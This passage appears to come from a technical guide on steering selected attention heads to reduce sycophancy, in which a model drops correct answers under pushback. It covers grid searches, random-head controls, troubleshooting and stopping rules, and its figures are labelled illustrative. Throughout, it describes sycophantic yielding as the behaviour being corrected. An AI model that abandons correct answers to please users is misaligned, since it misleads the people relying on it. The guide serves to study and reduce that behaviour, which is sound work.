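### Choosing the number of heads and the strength together

The developer tests four head counts at four strengths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers dropped at each setting, with a dash where the setting broke one of the limits. The figures are illustrative.

| Heads steered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 36 |
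| 20 | 47 | 43 | 33 | – |
| 40 | 44 | 31 | – | – |
| 80 | 37 | – | – | – |

Choosing the number of heads and the strength separately would miss the best combination. At strength 16, only ten heads are usable, and they score 36%. At strength 2, the best choice is 80 heads, which score 37%. Both barely beat the prompt. Searching the whole grid finds that 40 heads at strength 4 lower the score to 31%. Strength 4 is a quarter of the matched strength, at which 40 heads broke the limits.

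Steering twenty heads at strength 8 scores 33%, and a difference of two answers in 100 could easily be due to chance. When two settings score about the same, the gentler edit is the better choice because it keeps each head closer to its normal range.

The grid takes 16 × 300 = 4,800 generated answers, so ranking with attribution patching uses a tiny part of the total compute. It is worth extending a grid until results get worse, because stronger steering doesn't always have more effect. When Miehling and colleagues strengthened PASTA on Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following improved until the strength factor reached about 10 to 15, then declined along with answer quality.

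### Confirming the choice on new data

The developer now freezes the heads, vectors and strength, and draws 19 random sets of 40 heads for comparison. Each set has the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, which separates the choice of heads from the choice of layers. Random heads may have shorter vectors, so the budget rule gives each set its own four strengths to try. Tuning the strengths takes 19 × 4 × 300 = 22,800 answers, nearly five times as many as the grid.

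With 19 random sets, a useless ranking would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing a set that beats them all, because the chosen set would be like one more random draw. With only three random sets, the chance would be 1 in 4.

These are the illustrative results for 300 new questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Method | Correct answers dropped (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 51 |
| System prompt | 39 |
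| Chosen heads | 32 |
| Random heads, median of 19 sets | 45 |
| Random heads, best set | 37 |

The chosen heads beat every random set and beat the prompt by 21 answers. Because both methods used the same questions, we can count the disagreements. Suppose the chosen heads kept 45 answers that the prompted model dropped, and dropped 24 that it kept. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{69} \approx 8.3$ answers. A lead of 21 is about 2.5 times that, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The other measures must also stay within their limits on the new prompts.

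If a test asks the model to choose between lettered options, the developer should repeat it with the options in reverse order. *Don't Blame The Preferences* did this to distinguish a change in sycophancy from a greater tendency to pick "Agree". It also steered the prompt and the answer separately, and tested random directions of the same size as the real one.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
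|---|---|---|
| No effect | The edit isn't running, is too weak, or uses a poor vector | Raise the strength until the text breaks; if the behavior still hasn't changed, rebuild the vector |
| Correct format, wrong content | The edit overemphasizes an instruction or changes only the wording | Score content separately; steer fewer heads or use less strength |
| Repetitive text | Too much strength, or edits building up across layers | Lower the strength, then reduce the number of layers |
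| Success only on the original prompts | The pairs share a template, or the heads respond to one word | Vary the wording, rebuild the vectors and rank again |
| A second behavior shifts | The vector or the heads serve both behaviors | Add pairs that separate the two; remove the second direction from the vector |
| Random heads do as well | The test is too easy, or the location matters little | Use harder prompts; if the tie remains, steer every head weakly or one layer |

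When steering has no effect, increasing the strength doesn't always help. Tallini and colleagues found one case where every method failed, sycophancy on Llama, and even a multiplier of 159 made no useful difference there. After a sweep that wide, the vector is the first thing to suspect.

PASTA's JSON result on GPT-J is the clearest example of output with the correct format but the wrong content. The equivalent here would be a model that outputs "I stand by my answer" and then gives a different one.

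Steering can cause repetition even in layers where probes work well. Genadi and colleagues found that probes detected sycophancy very accurately in some MLP layers, but steering several of those layers at once produced text such as "Einstein, but Einstein". In Llama 3.2 3B, steering four MLP layers also lowered the accuracy of first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

If a second behavior shifts, the developer can build a vector $w$ for that behavior and subtract the part of $v$ that lies along it:

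$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Ma and colleagues found that unsupported yielding and justified correction shared many heads and had positively aligned vectors. They then tried a similar method to separate the two directions, but the gains were modest and varied by model. Subtraction can't help much if the two behaviors rely on the same later computation.

### When to stop

If the prompt meets the target within the limits, the developer doesn't need to rank attention heads. A prompt is also the better choice when the model changes often, because each new version may need new vectors, a new ranking and new random controls. Repeating that work is hard to justify if the edit beats the prompt by only a few answers.

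A broader target is better when steering random heads works as well as steering the chosen ones, or when a narrow edit exceeds the limits before it outperforms steering a single layer. Steering every head weakly doesn't require ranking them, and one layer is easier to maintain than 40 heads.

The search within a grid should end when adding heads or increasing strength improves results by no more than the noise. A rate near 30% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so selecting settings for a two-point improvement mostly means fitting the validation set.

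A failure on new data justifies one more attempt with more varied pairs, followed by a test on prompts the developer hasn't used before. Reusing the old test set would make it a second validation set. If the second attempt also fails, it makes sense to keep the best prompt and consider retraining the model, with the same check that it still accepts good evidence.
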